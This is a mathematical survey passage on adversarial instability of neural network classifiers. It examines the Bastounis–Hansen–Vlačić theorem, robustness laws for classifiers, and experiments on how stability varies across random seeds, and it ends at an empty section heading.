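The 2023 theorem about the cubes builds on *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, in which Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved that for certain data every accurate ReLU network of a given architecture is unstable, although a larger network is accurate and stable. The journal version (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) has the same main theorem, Theorem 2.2.

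Fix an architecture whose hidden layers have $N_1, \dots, N_{L-1}$ neurons. Let $r$ be the number of training examples, $s$ the number of validation examples, $q$ the number of failures we want to guarantee, and $\gamma$ the probability we allow for an unlucky sample. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there is an uncountable family of distributions for which the theorem holds whenever

$$r + s \ \ge\ C \max\Big\{\gamma^{-3},\ q^{3/2}\big[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\},$$

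where the constant $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With probability above $1 - \gamma$, three things are then true:

- Some network of this architecture has zero loss and is correct on all $r + s$ examples.
- Every network of this architecture, however anyone trained it, is wrong on at least $q$ of the examples after the same small change to each. The change is shorter than $\varepsilon$, affects at most two coordinates and leaves the correct label as it was.
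- Another network is correct at every example and everywhere within $(C\max(r,s)/\gamma)^{-4}$ of it, measured by the largest change to any coordinate.

The proof uses data arranged in stripes. The correct label depends only on the first coordinate, and it alternates between 0 and 1 from one stripe to the next. The stripes become narrower towards zero, and each contains one possible data point. The second coordinate is 0 when the label is 0 and a small number $\delta$ when the label is 1. In one version of the construction, the stripe boundaries are at $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on:

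| Stripe | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Label | Distance to the nearest stripe boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.400 | $\delta$ | 1 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.222 | $\delta$ | 1 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.095 | $\delta$ | 1 | 0.0043 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | $\delta$ | 1 | 0.00005 |

A single ReLU neuron can fit all of these points using the second coordinate. The score $\max(0, x_2/\delta)$ is 1 at every label-1 point and 0 at every label-0 point. But subtracting $\delta$ from the second coordinate of a label-1 point lowers its score to 0.

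The network can instead follow the stripes along the first coordinate, but this takes many neurons. On the line where all the other coordinates are zero, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off at most once, so the layer cuts the line into at most $N_1 + 1$ intervals and is linear on each of them. The next layer can cut each interval into at most $N_2 + 1$ smaller ones, and so on, so the whole network has at most $(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)$ linear pieces on the line. Within one piece the score only rises or only falls, so the predicted label changes at most once, while the correct label changes at every stripe. If a piece contains $3m$ points with alternating labels, the network gets at least $m$ of them wrong.

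Now take any network that is correct on the whole sample, and subtract $\delta$ from the second coordinate of every label-1 example. All the examples now lie on the line with their correct labels unchanged. If there are too many of them for the number of pieces, the network must be wrong on some. The label-0 examples have not moved, so all the errors are at label-1 examples, and the same change caused every one of them. (The proof adds a tiny shift of the first coordinate to obtain uncountably many such changes.)

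### How large the sample is and how small the radius

The exponents in the theorem come from the probabilities of the stripes, which fall so slowly that distant stripes keep appearing in the sample. A sample of $n$ examples contains on the order of $n^{2/3}$ different points. For these to outnumber the linear pieces, $n$ must grow like the number of pieces to the power $3/2$. The number of the most distant stripe in the sample can be as large as about $n^2/\gamma^2$. Since stripe $k$ is about $1/k^2$ wide, the guaranteed radius of the stable network shrinks like $(\gamma/n)^4$.

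The constants in the proof make these numbers extreme, since $C$ must be at least about four million. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, one guaranteed failure and $\gamma = 0.1$, the theorem requires about four billion examples, and the stable network's guaranteed radius is around $10^{-69}$. The sample size is much larger than necessary, since 100 neurons give at most 101 linear pieces and about 300 alternating points are already too many. But the shrinking radius is a property of the data, because each new stripe is narrower than the last.

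The contrast between "unstable" and "stable" also depends on $\delta$ being smaller than the narrowest stripe in the sample. For any sample size, one can choose $\varepsilon$, and with it $\delta$, small enough. But if the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows, the "unstable" network eventually becomes the more stable of the two. With a threshold at $1/2$, the single neuron keeps its label under any change smaller than $\delta/2$. For $\delta = 0.01$ this is 0.005, about a hundred times the distance from the point in stripe 100 to the edge of its stripe.

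The theorem also does not guarantee that a large share of the data is unstable. For a fixed architecture, the guaranteed $q$ grows only like $n^{2/3}$, so $q/n$ goes to zero. A network with enough neurons could follow the first 100 stripes and use the second coordinate only for the remaining stripes, which carry about 11% of the probability. By contrast, the unstable network in the 2023 theorem fails on nearly half of the data.

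### Why the cubes allow a stable network of the same size

A cube in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ faces, and the gap between the classes stays the same whatever the sample size. An architecture with $2n$ neurons in its first hidden layer can therefore contain a stable network for any amount of data. With the stripes, the number of label changes grows with the sample size, so any fixed architecture eventually has too few linear pieces for them.

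A larger network removes this obstacle for a given sample. The stable network in the proof has one hidden layer with roughly $2C(\max(r,s)/\gamma)^2$ neurons. But this larger architecture can also represent the single-neuron solution, by setting the spare neurons' weights to zero. Both networks then have zero loss, so the loss again doesn't distinguish them.

Below that size, no change to the training procedure can help, because the theorem covers every network of the architecture. A loss on scores ruled out the unstable cube, but it does not rule out the single neuron, whose scores are exactly 0 and 1. A strict cap on the weights could exclude the neuron, because its weight of $1/\delta$ is large, but the networks that remain are still inaccurate or unstable. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić point out that this limit also applies to adversarial training, which could gain stability here only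 by losing accuracy.

The proof shows that for some problems a stable network has to grow with the sample. It does not support their broader claim that the theorem explains why deep learning produces "universally unstable" networks. The proof concerns an architecture that stays fixed as the data grow, whereas engineers usually choose a network's size with the dataset in mind, and nothing in it connects its stripes with photographs or speech.

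The stripes also give a result about computing a network (Theorem 3.4 in the 2021 version, Theorem 3.5 in the journal). Suppose an algorithm can read the training inputs to any finite precision but not exactly. If $\delta$ is positive, however small, a network of the given size can fit all the points. If $\delta = 0$ and there are enough stripes, every such network has an error of at least $1/2$ at one or more points. The correct outputs in the two cases therefore differ by nearly $1/2$ on at least one example, but the algorithm cannot tell the cases apart from finitely many digits. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that no randomised algorithm can compute these approximate minimisers with probability better than $1/2$ on all such training sets. The argument relies on the limited precision of the inputs, not on local minima, and fails if the algorithm can read the inputs exactly.

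### Fitting noise with too few parameters

Size also matters when the pattern is simple but some of the labels are wrong. Bubeck and Sellke's "universal law of robustness" (2021) concerns functions that fit such data more closely than the noise should allow. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a function with $p$ parameters that does this for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least

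$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A network that fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions with about $n$ parameters has a Lipschitz constant at least of order $\sqrt d$. The network needs about $nd$ parameters to keep this constant from growing with the dimension.

The main assumption is isoperimetry, a property of evenly spread high-dimensional data such as points on a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is close to its average value on almost all of the data:

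$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)},$$

where $c$ is a constant of the distribution. Suppose the noise adds a random sign to each example. The chance that a fixed function's values line up with these signs by an average of $\alpha$ is then roughly $e^{-nd\alpha^2/L^2}$, ignoring constants. A class with $p$ parameters behaves like a collection of about $e^p$ functions. For one of them to succeed, $p$ must be at least of order $nd\alpha^2/L^2$, which gives the bound on $L$.

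This does not apply directly to classifiers. A function that jumps between labels has no finite Lipschitz constant on a connected region, and the Lipschitz constant of a network's score depends on how the score is scaled. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, add that the constant also depends on the numbers chosen as labels. If two classes are a small distance apart, labelling them 0 and 1000 instead of 0 and 1 makes the Lipschitz constant a thousand times larger, although the task is the same.

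They propose a measure called class stability, which is the robustness radius added up over the input region $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\int_{\mathcal{M}} r_f(x)\,dx.$$

Liu and Hansen count everything outside the region where a function is defined as a different class, so the region's edge is also a boundary. They prove that for any measurable classification function on a closed and bounded region, there is a network whose class stability is higher than the function's or only slightly lower, and which disagrees with the function only on a set of arbitrarily small volume. The proof uses a version of class stability that ignores sets of zero volume. The theorem does not limit the network's size, and Liu and Hansen leave open whether an algorithm can find such a network.

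### A law of robustness for classifiers

The extension of Bubeck and Sellke's law to classifiers is due to von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, which von Berg and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. They define class stability as an average over the data distribution instead of an integral over volume:

$$S(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[r_f(x)\big].$$

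Because $S$ is an average, a large radius at one point can offset a tiny radius at another. In the four-point example, the average radius is 1.5 whether the threshold is at 0 or 0.99. For the cubes with the axis-point data, moving the boundary away from the corners moves it towards the axis points by the same amount, so the stable and unstable cubes both have a class stability of about 0.342. A high $S$ therefore does not rule out the instability in the 2023 theorem.

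The law assumes a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of classifiers. A network with a fixed number of digits per parameter belongs to such a class, and $p = \log|\mathcal{F}|$ is then proportional to the number of parameters. Suppose that $p \ge n$ and that even the best classifier in the class has a population risk $R^*$ of at least $\alpha$, because of label noise or because the class does not contain the right function. Under isoperimetry and some technical conditions, if the sample is large enough, then with high probability every classifier whose empirical risk is below $R^* - \alpha$ satisfies

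$$S(f) < \max\left\{\frac{3K}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{cp}{nd}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\alpha}}\right\}$$

for an absolute constant $K$. In high dimensions, with $p$ close to $n$, the right-hand side is small. It reaches a fixed size only when $p$ is of order $nd$.

The proof replaces the classifier with its signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. This distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however abruptly the labels jump, so isoperimetry applies to it. Von Berg and colleagues use isoperimetry to bound the Rademacher complexity of the stable classifiers, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. In the refined version, the bound is, up to a constant, the largest of $1/\sqrt n$, $\sqrt{cp/(nd)}/S$ and $2e^{-dS^2/(8c)}$. When this bound is small, no classifier in the class can have an empirical risk far below its population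 risk, so any classifier that does must have a lower class stability than the class requires.

Isoperimetry also keeps the signed distance within about $\sqrt{c/d}$ of its mean for most inputs. If a classifier gives each label to half of the inputs, that mean must be close to zero, so $S(f)$ is at most about $4.2\sqrt{c/d}$, however many parameters the network has. With $c = 1$ and the 3072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, this limit is about 0.075 for data of length about 1. On a single cloud of such data, a classifier can be much more stable only if it gives nearly every input the same label.

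The law makes more sense when the data form several clouds, such as one per class, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to such mixtures. A stable classifier can give each cloud a single label. To fit a mislabelled example, it needs a small region with the other label around it. Specifying the positions of up to $n$ such regions in $d$ dimensions takes about $nd$ numbers, which matches the parameter count in the law. Network A in the 100-cluster example similarly used one neuron with $d$ incoming weights for each cluster.

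For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, $nd$ is about 154 million. But von Berg and colleagues suggest that $d$ can be the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. If that were 30, $nd$ would be only 1.5 million. The constant $K$ is also unknown, so the law describes how the required size scales, but we cannot use it to determine whether a particular network is large enough.

The law does not apply to the cubes, because the best possible risk there is zero and a network can fit the data perfectly without fitting any noise. In ten dimensions, the stable network for the cube needs only 20 hidden neurons, or 241 parameters, to fit 1000 examples, even though $nd$ is 10,000. The law does not apply to the stripes either, because the single-neuron network has no errors.

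In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that class stability rose with the width of the network, as did a related measure based on score margins. Both measures tracked test accuracy, while measures based on the norms of the weights were largely uninformative. The rise with width agrees with the law, but this correlation does not show that the parameter count caused the improvement. The law also makes a large number of parameters necessary for stability but not sufficient. Vardi and colleagues, for example, found that even very wide networks were fragile in their experiments.

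### Features that predict the label but change easily

The second coordinate of the stripes predicts the label perfectly, but a tiny change removes this signal. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea that ordinary datasets contain many such "non-robust features", and that networks are vulnerable because they use them. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić explain the instability in their theorem this way. On the stripes, though, the first coordinate already contains all the information in the second, so a large enough network can ignore the second without losing accuracy.

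However, if the fragile feature carries information about the label that no other part of the input has, a network that ignores it has a higher loss. In the single-author preprint *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, Rajput (2026) analyses this case in a linear model and calls the sensitivity that the loss leaves in place a "geometric blind spot" of ERM.

In the model, the input has two parts, a signal $u$ and a nuisance $v$, whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussian variables. The label is a real number,

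$$y = a \cdot u + \rho\, b \cdot v + \text{noise},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors of length 1 and $\rho$ is positive. Whether $v$ deserves the name "nuisance" is a judgement about how people will use the network. In the training data it really does help to predict $y$.

The function $f(x) = a \cdot u + \rho\, b \cdot v$ minimises the expected squared loss. Ignoring the nuisance raises that loss by exactly $\rho^2$, however much data there is, so the more sensitive network fits better than one that ignores the nuisance.

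Rajput splits the network into an encoder $\phi$, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into a prediction. Moving the input by one unit along $b$ changes the best prediction by $\rho$. If the decoder has Lipschitz constant $L$, the representation must move by at least $\rho/L$ on average. So if one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, the expected squared movement of the representation, to a linear approximation, is at least

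$$\frac{\sigma^2\rho^2}{L^2}.$$

The printed theorem multiplies this floor by a constant $C(P)$, defined by the strength and variance of the signal. The constant is unnecessary for the proof and equals 1 in the model as stated. Rajput calls it an artefact of how the bound is written. For the exact movement instead of its linear approximation, the proof gives half of this floor, provided $\sigma$ is small enough.

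This lower bound can also be tightened. The network has to respond to the signal as well as the nuisance, and applying the same argument to both gives $\sigma^2(1+\rho^2)/L^2$. This is positive even when $\rho = 0$ and the label contains no nuisance. The total movement is therefore a poor measure of a blind spot, and the informative part of the proof is the bound on movement along $b$ alone. The value of $L$ matters too, because dividing the representation by ten and making the decoder ten times steeper reduces the squared movement by a factor of 100 without changing any prediction.

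The nuisance in this model also isn't especially fragile, since it varies as widely as the signal. With $\rho = 0.3$, the best predictor has a total slope of about 1.04, compared with 1 for a predictor that ignores the nuisance. If $b \cdot v$ instead had a standard deviation of 0.01 but contributed as much to the label as before, the best predictor would have a slope of 30 along $b$, so a change of 0.01 would move the prediction by 0.3. Ignoring the nuisance would reduce the slope to 1 but raise the squared error by 0.09. Minimising the loss therefore favours using the kind of feature that could make a network vulnerable to small changes.

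The argument requires the nuisance to add information about the label once the signal is known. Rajput's motivating example is a set of chest X-rays in which marks left by the scanner correlate with the diagnosis. If the marks add no information about the diagnosis beyond the visible signs of disease, the best predictor doesn't need them and the theorem does not apply. The second coordinate of the stripes also adds no information, and only the network's limited size forces it to use that coordinate. Rajput also extends the result to other losses, including cross-entropy, but with unspecified constants.

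### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Rajput also trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them with a new score for the layout of the representation. The score is the average distance between images of the same class divided by the average distance between class centres, so a lower score means tighter and better separated classes. The noise-matching method penalises any difference between the representations of an image and a noisy copy. A control used the noisy copies in training without the penalty.

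| Training | Layout score, clean images | Layout score with noise of 0.2 | Sensitivity of the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.093 | 2.468 | 34.58 |
| Noisy copies, no penalty | 1.074 | 1.646 | 13.09 |
| Noise matching | 0.904 | 1.305 | 8.08 |
| Adversarial | 1.353 | 1.892 | 2.99 |

(The last column is an estimate of the Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian, which measures its average response to small changes in all directions.)

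Adversarial training gave the least sensitive representation but the worst layout on clean images. Rajput had predicted that this could happen, because adversarial training suppresses sensitivity in the worst direction but not necessarily as much in the others. At noise levels of 0.1 and above, however, the adversarially trained network had a better layout score than the ordinary one.

The adversarial figures for clean images are averages over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.020 for the layout score, but the other rows come from one run each. The score is Rajput's own measure and does not involve the decision boundary, so a poor score does not imply a small robustness radius. The theorem explains little of the measurements, since Rajput estimates that its bounds are 100 to 1000 times too loose for this network.

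A separate test with a one-step adversarial attack measures stability more directly. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range, accuracy was 60.7% with noise matching and 47.3% with ordinary training. But noise matching also had higher accuracy without an attack, 81.5% against 70.4%, so the attack lowered the two networks' accuracies by 21 and 23 percentage points. At 4/255, their accuracies were almost equal, at 45.3% and 44.5%. Rajput's table for this attack leaves out the adversarially trained network, so it doesn't show whether that network's poorer layout made it less robust.

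In another experiment, the error was higher when training suppressed the wrong feature. On QM9, a dataset for predicting properties of molecules, noise matching had an average error of 45.3 when the noise moved the atoms and 22.0 when it altered other features of the atoms. The atoms' positions help determine many of these properties, so a network that does not respond to them loses necessary information.

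## Do real networks with equal test accuracy differ in stability?

By the theorem, a stable and an unstable network can fit certain data equally well. To find such a pair in practice, we first need data that a stable network can fit. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differed by less than the amount an adversary could change either one, no classifier could label both correctly and be stable at both.

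### How far apart the classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between classes in four image collections. For each image, it found the nearest training image with a different label, taking distance to be the largest difference in any single pixel value. The collections included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class selection from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

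| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to another class | Usual size of adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

A classifier can be stable to changes of size $\varepsilon$ at two examples with different labels only if the examples are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. All four datasets meet this condition. SVHN meets it by the smallest margin, and only after Yang and colleagues excluded three faulty images out of 73,257. The theorem's assumption of a gap between the classes is therefore realistic for these datasets.

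Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is always correct and has a radius of at least $r$ at every example. It assigns each input to the nearest class. A change shorter than $r$ leaves an example less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so its label stays the same.

This classifier requires knowing every input that each class can produce. With only a sample, it copies the label of the nearest training example, and that label can be wrong for a new image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that the guarantee from measured separation holds only near the measured images.

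Finding a stable classifier can also take far more data than finding an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for linear classifiers on certain well-separated distributions. The number of examples needed for accuracy under adversarial changes grows at least linearly with the dimension, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy does not depend on it.

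Yang and colleagues trained some standard networks with access to the test set to check that such networks can be both accurate and stable on these images. A wide ResNet reached 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 99.99% under an attack of size 0.031. Because of that access, its scores don't show how it would perform on new photographs. They are still fair evidence that a stable network can fit the data, since the loss in the theorem also covers both training and validation examples.

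### Two networks with the same accuracy

Yang and colleagues' main experiments, which used no test images in training, include something close to the pair of networks in the theorem. Each pair of rows below compares two networks with the same architecture. The version of robust self-training used here adds a loss on adversarially changed inputs to the ordinary loss.

| Dataset and training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy under attack | Test accuracy under attack |
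|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 100.00% | 99.20% | 60.28% | 59.83% |
| MNIST, robust self-training | 100.00% | 99.34% | 99.69% | 96.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |

On MNIST, the two networks differ by only 14 of the 10,000 test images, but the attack fools one on about 40% of the images and the other on under 4%. Neither training accuracy nor test accuracy reveals this difference.

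On CIFAR-10, the networks have nearly the same accuracy on the training images, but the more stable one is ten percentage points less accurate on the test images. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for this loss, since the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and stable. The separation makes that explanation possible, but doesn't show that a learner could find such a classifier from 50,000 images.

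These figures come from a single run per method and a ten-step attack. A network that withstands this attack may still fail under a better one, although a second attack led to similar conclusions. The networks tied in accuracy, but Yang and colleagues do not report whether they had the same cross-entropy.

The MNIST pair shows that equally accurate networks can differ greatly in stability when one of them is trained to be stable. To see how much networks from ordinary training vary, researchers repeat the training with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

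### The first seed experiments

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of those examples on average.

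McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentence pairs designed to defeat simple shortcuts. In one category, the second sentence swaps subject and object: "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points, but every network failed almost completely on a category with passive sentences, where the best score was 4%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found that the networks that used syntax and those that relied on word overlap lay in separate basins of the loss surface.

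A year later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger pre-trained network, BiT, 30 times, varying the seed and the distribution of the starting weights.

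They tested both groups on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation to the standard test images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracies for corruptions at their highest strength, with standard deviations across runs in brackets.

| Network | Standard test | Pixelation | Contrast | Motion blur | Brightness | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
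| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 10.0% (0.7) | 60.7% (0.3) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 51.5% (0.8) | 72.3% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between runs depends heavily on the test. For ResNet-50, it is over twenty times as large under pixelation as on the standard test, but only about twice as large on ObjectNet. Within each group, the correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy under corruption was too weak to distinguish from zero, so the run with the best standard accuracy would not reliably have been the most accurate under corruption.

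### Certified stability across seeds

Neither experiment measured the distance from an example to the decision boundary. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, came much closer. They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST with ordinary cross-entropy and weight decay, and stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then used a verification program to try to prove, for 100 test images per network, that no change up to a given size could alter the predicted label.

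The networks' test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, smaller than the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set. For changes of size 0.007, the program succeeded on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. The best and worst seeds were 83 points apart.

This spread is large partly because of the sizes at which Le and Cao measured it. Between sizes 0.006 and 0.008, the average share of certified images falls from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points is therefore roughly what we would see if the networks' certified radii typically differed by 0.001, or about one-seventh. Le and Cao repeated the experiment on photographs of the surface of Mars, labelled by whether they show frost. The spread was at most 11.8 points, but a similar calculation again gives a typical difference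 in radius of about one-seventh. Equally accurate networks therefore do differ in stability, but the difference is modest compared with the theorem, where one radius is zero and the other is not.

The certified share is also an imperfect measure of stability. The program had five minutes per image, and running out of time does not show that an adversarial change exists. Some seeds may produce networks that are harder to analyse but no less stable. Because training stopped at a fixed accuracy, the runs could also differ in length, and longer training can change the margin even when the accuracy stays the same.

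Some of the variation on MNIST seems to come from differences between the networks rather than from the choice of images. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the networks' certified shares on the two halves had a correlation above 0.96. On the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.31, so a network that looks unusually stable on one set of Mars images may be unremarkable on another.

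Paiton and colleagues found less variation using a different measure. They trained ordinary and robust MNIST networks with five seeds each and counted the perpendicular directions in which they could find a nearby decision boundary. The counts varied only slightly between seeds, with no significant outliers. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary training with different seeds gives broadly similar boundaries at somewhat different distances.

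### Speech and language models

Recent work on larger models mostly compares seeds on new kinds of data or new tasks, not on small changes to the input. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a two-billion-parameter speech recognition model using six seeds. Word error rates varied across seeds by 0.04 points on held-out recordings like those used in training, and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The seed with the lowest error on the familiar recordings had the highest error on Common Voice. For an eight-billion-parameter version with three seeds, error rates varied by 0.06 points on the familiar recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

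All six runs started from identical weights, so initialisation could not have caused the variation. Switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, left 78% of the spread in the study's main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups. Ginjala and colleagues suspect that the order of the training examples caused the remaining variation, though they did not control the small numerical differences that arise on graphics processors.

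More data helped only in some cases. Increasing the clean speech from 100 to 460 hours increased the spread in the main measure by a factor of 1.37. Expanding the data to 960 hours, including harder recordings, reduced the seed's influence on most measures. This resembles the theorem, in which more examples from the same distribution cannot distinguish the two networks. However, a smaller experiment designed to separate the effect of the recordings' variety from that of their quantity was inconclusive.

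Models with nearly the same held-out loss can also differ in how well they generalise after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found this across 266 pre-training seeds, comparing each at the point where its held-out loss was within 0.005 of 0.960. In a grid of ten seeds, success depended on the combination of initial weights and data order, and neither predicted the result on its own.

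Other studies find much less variation. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. They found largely consistent behaviour apart from some outlier runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for three seeds at three billion parameters, with a range of 0.5 points in average task performance and 1.6 points on a test of grammar. Three seeds would easily miss a rare outlier, but these results make it hard to claim that language models in general vary greatly from seed to seed.

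Sometimes the models are not equally accurate. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that accuracy on COPA, a small reasoning test, had a variance of 12.83 across five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Differences on a finite test set can also be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. For the smaller model, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the population error was only 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs really did differ in accuracy.

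### Which results bear on the theorem

The theorem concerns networks with the same error but different robustness radii, so the closest evidence is Yang and colleagues' pair of MNIST networks, which differ greatly in robustness at equal accuracy. Le and Cao also found smaller differences between seeds, which suggest how much robustness varies by chance in ordinary training.

Separately, nearly all ordinarily trained image classifiers are fragile. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, their accuracy under attack was 0.00% on CIFAR-10, 2.66% on SVHN and 7.89% on Restricted ImageNet. If networks trained from different seeds all score near zero, they hardly differ in stability at that attack size. Changing the training data can help a little. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which ordinary training on a version of CIFAR-10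 built to contain only robust features gave some robustness. Accuracy under changes of 8/255 was still only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

Fragility in all trained networks is compatible with the theorem but does not by itself support it, because it could also occur if no stable network fits the data. The network that Yang and colleagues trained with the test images makes this explanation unlikely for CIFAR-10 at the usual attack size. The remaining question is mostly about gradient descent, which seems to reach fragile networks repeatedly rather than fragile and stable ones equally often.

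Differences under distribution shift are less closely related to the theorem. Strong pixelation is a large, visible change, but a network with a tiny robustness radius may still classify pixelated images well, because the nearest adversarial change can lie in a different direction. McCoy's sentence pairs test almost the opposite of stability, since the failing networks did not respond to a change in word order that mattered. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) scores image classifiers separately for adversarial changes, corruptions and new kinds of images. In both these results and the theorem, the ambiguity arises because the training loss does little to constrain a network's outputs away from the training data.

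A theoretical example from D'Amour and colleagues shows another way to misread such comparisons. They analyse wide networks with random, fixed first layers and trained second layers. Two such networks have the same error on ordinary data, but a small input shift chosen to harm one can triple its error while barely affecting the other. The other network has its own damaging shift, so neither is more stable overall.

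The same caution applies to defences that switch between models. A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within a stated tolerance of the best. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proposes switching, after an attack, to another model that has nearly the same accuracy but disagrees with the first on the attacked inputs. This can stop an attack designed for the first model, but an adversary who knows about the replacement can look for its weaknesses too.

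### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would train many networks with the same architecture, data and number of training steps, then compare only those with the same training loss and test errors too close to tell apart. For each network, it would estimate the robustness radius at individual images, using the shortest successful attack as an upper limit and the largest proven safe distance as a lower one. Dividing the radius by half the distance to the nearest image of another class would show how large it is relative to the available distance. Le and Cao's experiment has the repeated runs and the lower limits, but not the upper limits or the matched training length.

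Repeated runs would still miss networks that ordinary training rarely reaches. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing the full set of near-optimal neural networks is generally intractable, so experiments sample only the part that their training procedures can reach. The test should therefore also search deliberately for networks that differ in stability. It could start from one trained network and reduce the radii in one copy and increase them in another, while keeping the training and held-out errors unchanged. The difference between the two copies' radii would show how much stability can vary at the same error.

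The experimenters would need to record the cross-entropy as well as the error, because the theorem's exact tie is between the labels the networks predict. If the deliberately fragile copies kept the same error but always had a higher cross-entropy at a comparable score scale, then cross-entropy, the loss used in practice, would contain some information about stability that the error lacks.

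## Can testing or certification reveal the difference after training?

A held-out test set cannot separate the theorem's two networks, because both correctly label every input that the distribution can produce. But anyone who has the trained network can add a tiny random change to an example and check whether the predicted label changes. In the ten-dimensional case, the unstable network's prediction almost always changes at a label-1 example, while the stable network's never changes. Half of the examples have label 1, so testing one noisy copy of each of ten examples exposes the unstable network about 99.9% of the time.

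Bastounis and colleagues call their theorem "Inevitability, typicality and undetectability of instability", but the instability is undetectable only to someone who looks at the loss alone.

A standard adversarial attack could do worse than noise here. Such attacks use the gradient of the score to find the direction that raises the loss fastest, then move the input that way. At a corner of the unstable cube, every hidden neuron is at or below its switching point, and most software sets the ReLU's derivative at that point to zero. The gradient is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Starting from a slightly shifted input fixes this. On trained networks, by contrast, gradient attacks usually succeed where noise fails.

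### The chance that noise crosses a flat boundary

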